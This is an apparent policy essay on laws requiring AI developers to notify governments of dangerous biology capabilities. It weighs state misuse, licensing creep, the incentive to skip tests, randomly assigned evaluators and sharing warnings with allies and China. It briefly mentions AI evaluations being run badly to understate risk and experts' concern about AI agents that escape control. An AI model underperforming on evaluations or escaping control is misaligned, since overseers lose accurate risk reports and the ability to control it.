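If a government received notices about AI and biology, other countries would have no reliable way to check that it used them only for defence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could give other countries credible signs of its intentions, and they mention the annual declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange. But the Soviet Union submitted these declarations while hiding its biological weapons work.

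Visits can be more convincing. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head, has written that he believed the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. But a government can hide a copy of an AI model much more easily than a factory.

A notice alone would give a state very little help with a weapon. Officials would learn that a model has a dangerous ability, but they couldn't use it without the model, and a state with a serious weapons programme already employs skilled scientists. It could also buy access to the model after release or download an open-weight one later. Letting officials test the model is more worrying, particularly if they work for an agency with a military mission. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own computers and having a civilian agency do the testing. But the people who know most about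 real biological threats often work for military or intelligence agencies.

A government that can forbid a model's release might also keep using the model itself. This risk of state misuse justifies strict limits on who tests a model and what they can take away. The risk also depends on which government is involved, since independent courts, a free press and protected whistleblowers would make a secret programme harder to hide.

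### How notice could turn into control

In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration's voluntary testing scheme was really a compulsory licence. Officials had already forced Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials giving permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected officials to keep refusing permission until they had a standard, and it wasn't clear that developers would be allowed to read that standard.

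He also doubted that the government could write a good one soon. It had hired a new head of CAISI with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. The agency's other staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gains from fewer restrictions.

Delaying a release is expensive because companies earn back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after its release. If a company replaces its best model every eight weeks, a 30-day wait that delays one model but not its successor takes away more than half of that model's time as the company's leading product. A company avoids this loss if it can notify the government without pausing its work.

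Ball's criticism is therefore about approval. He considers the catastrophic risks serious, and he supports national laws that would make companies publish their safety plans. He recalls that people in AI policy had spent years trying to alert officials to these risks early, so that they wouldn't overreact when the dangers became obvious. He says the administration was poorly prepared partly because some of its advisers had dismissed the risks. This suggests earlier notice might have led to calmer decisions, though one episode can't establish that.

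A company that gives the US government early notice of a model can't be sure that officials won't try to stop the model, even if the company isn't asking for approval. The government can already do so with an export-control order, and an honest notice might give it a reason to. But it also had this power over Fable 5, where the decisive information came from a rival. Withholding notice would leave the power in place and make officials rely more on rumours and competitors, so it makes more sense to limit the power.

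It would help if officials published their criteria. In biology, they could state which abilities concern them, which safeguards they consider adequate and how long they will take to decide, while keeping the test questions secret. Ball thinks nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and would start from the companies' own safety frameworks. Government-certified private auditors would check that companies follow these frameworks, and might later help to write common rules. He admits that at first the auditors would only check a company against its own promises, so a company with weak promises could pass.

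Court review is the other main remedy. One option in Anthropic's framework is to require an agency to sue before it fines a company or restricts a model. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Another option would let the agency act only on listed failures, such as a missing risk report or an unqualified evaluator, or when the company's risk assessment or an outside evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

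That last limit could cause trouble in biology. An intelligence agency might discover that a group was about to misuse a model that every evaluator had judged acceptable, and the regulator couldn't act on its own assessment of that danger. A better rule might let a judge see the secret evidence in private and decide quickly.

Ball's argument is very strong against a system in which companies need permission but can't find out how to get it. It supports a narrower conclusion when companies only have to notify the government, which is that the law should state in advance what officials may do with the information.

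### The incentive not to test

A company that must report worrying test results has a reason to avoid getting them. Suppose a biology test costs $1 million and has an even chance of a worrying result. If such a result only requires sending a notice, which costs another $1 million, the expected cost of testing is $1.5 million. If it also causes a delay that costs $100 million, the expected cost rises to $51.5 million.

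The incentive is perverse, because a company that strongly suspects its model is dangerous has the most to lose from testing it. In the example, though, most of the incentive comes from the delay. A duty to give notice would discourage testing much less, provided that companies trusted officials not to respond with a ban. Companies also have their own reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster and reassuring customers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published worrying results voluntarily. Those reasons aren't enough for every company, since Ho and Berg found that four of the eight developers they examined had published nothing about biological tests.

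The obvious remedy is to require companies to run the tests, whatever the results might be. Anthropic's framework would let an agency seek penalties from companies that skip a required test, with larger fines for repeated violations and for companies with more revenue. In the example with a costly delay, if the agency had a 50% chance of catching a skipped test, the fine would have to exceed $103 million to make testing worthwhile for the company.

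A company could still run a required test badly, for instance by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. Anthropic therefore wants each large developer to use at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review, which could say that the company had understated a risk or removed too much from the public report.

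If companies choose their own evaluators, they may pick whoever asks the fewest questions. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that governments could rate evaluators, assign the best ones to companies at random and pay them from a common fund.

Good evidence for this approach comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists ran an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

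Checking an AI evaluation is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because nobody knows for certain how well the model could have done. Assigning evaluators at random would still remove one reason for them to go easy on a company. The objection about testing is serious for any law that requires only reports, but lawmakers can largely answer it by requiring the tests and paying for independent evaluators.

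### Too many reports, or too few

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that definitions of dangerous AI abilities were too vague. A vague reporting duty can lead to too many reports, because companies send in anything that might later get them into trouble. It can also lead to too few, if companies fear that their reports won't be legally protected.

O'Brien and colleagues compare the first problem with the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. It received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, and its staff marked about 64,000 of them, fewer than one in 500, as urgent. Researchers at Stanford found that police struggled to tell which reports to investigate first, partly because many online platforms left useful information out of their reports.

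The CyberTipline also illustrates the second problem. American law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but not to look for it. Facebook made about 17.8 million reports in 2023, while Apple made 267. Their services differ, so the numbers don't measure how much abuse took place on each. But a company that looks less will usually find less to report, and the same would be true of dangerous AI abilities.

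AI is unlikely to produce a flood of reports on that scale. Even at the top of O'Brien and colleagues' estimate, each person in the coordinator's office would handle little more than one report a week. Most reports would come from five to ten companies that already run the relevant tests.

The more serious danger is that people who find a dangerous capability won't report it. Some companies worry that a leaked report would damage their reputation or reveal trade secrets. Others could face prosecution for the work behind a report. For example, a tester who found that a model could reproduce nuclear secrets might break secrecy laws by receiving them. Someone who made an illegal substance to confirm that a model could design it might also commit a crime. A reporting law would need to protect people who test and report in good faith, without excusing dangerous experiments.

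Clearer categories would help with both problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting a system from software security that sorts flaws by what people should do about them, from keeping watch to acting immediately. Users would also have to agree roughly how much harm each level means, since one person might use "high" for ten expected deaths and another for 1,000. A standard form would make it easier to spot missing information, and the office could look first at reports from testers it knew to be reliable.

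No definition will settle every case, but a duty to notify governments can work with a vaguer definition than a requirement to get their approval, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary delay.

### Which governments should be told?

Most leading developers are American, so a duty to tell the home government would usually mean telling the US government. But a pandemic started with help from an American model could kill people anywhere, and an American law wouldn't automatically cover a Chinese developer. Governments can regulate some foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets, as the European Union does. They can also test open-weight models themselves, but only once attackers can download them too.

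The home government could pass a warning on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing it with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or with the Australia Group, whose more than 40 members coordinate their export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group covers more of the companies that sell biological materials and equipment, but many more people would see whatever was shared with it, so a general warning would be safer than detailed test results.

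Poorer countries outside these groups might gain little from a warning alone. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on rules that linked virus sharing to access to vaccines and other benefits. A country asked to prepare for an AI-enabled pandemic could reasonably want help with disease monitoring and vaccines as well as the warning.

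Sharing with China is more difficult. On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes similar wording from both governments, except that the White House uses the term "super intelligence". The White House gave no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

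By November the plan had become only slightly more definite. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The most specific commitment Bessent described was to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

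The two governments can use the channel to share only what they know. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents, so a warning from Washington could depend on what a company had chosen to disclose.

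The channel may also not cover biology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists AI help with biological weapons among the dangers that concern both countries, but the experts quoted there and by VOA mostly discuss hacking, stolen models and AI agents that escape control. A worrying result in a laboratory test isn't an incident in the ordinary sense, so the two governments would have to decide explicitly to include such results.

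Washington has good reasons not to send Beijing a full notice. Chinese intelligence could learn which model to steal, and Chinese officials might read the notice as a threat. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead in AI. But China has leading open-weight developers and large DNA makers, so it could do a lot to prevent an attack that would harm both countries. The United States would badly want a warning if a Chinese company were about to publish a model that could help novices make a weapon.

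A limited exchange seems better than silence or full disclosure. One government could warn the other that a certain kind of help is likely to become widely available within months, without naming the company or describing its tests. The table shows one way to divide the information.

| Who is told | What they receive | What they could do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's home government | The full notice, and access to the model if needed | Protect the model, test it and prepare defences | Pressure on the company, or misuse by the state |
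| Close allies with their own testers | Main results, without sensitive details | Check the findings and prepare their own defences | More chances of a leak |
| Other countries | A general warning and advice on defence | Improve disease monitoring and DNA screening | Attracting attackers' attention |
| Rivals such as China | A warning that names no company or model | Tighten screening and watch their own developers | Theft, or mistaking the warning for a threat |

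The home government might keep the warning to itself, to protect a national company or because its intelligence agencies value the secret. The International Health Regulations require countries to tell the WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, but there is no similar rule for AI test results. A worldwide rule looks unlikely soon, since Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A national reporting law could still set a deadline, for example by requiring officials to warn allies before the model's release unless they record a reason for waiting.
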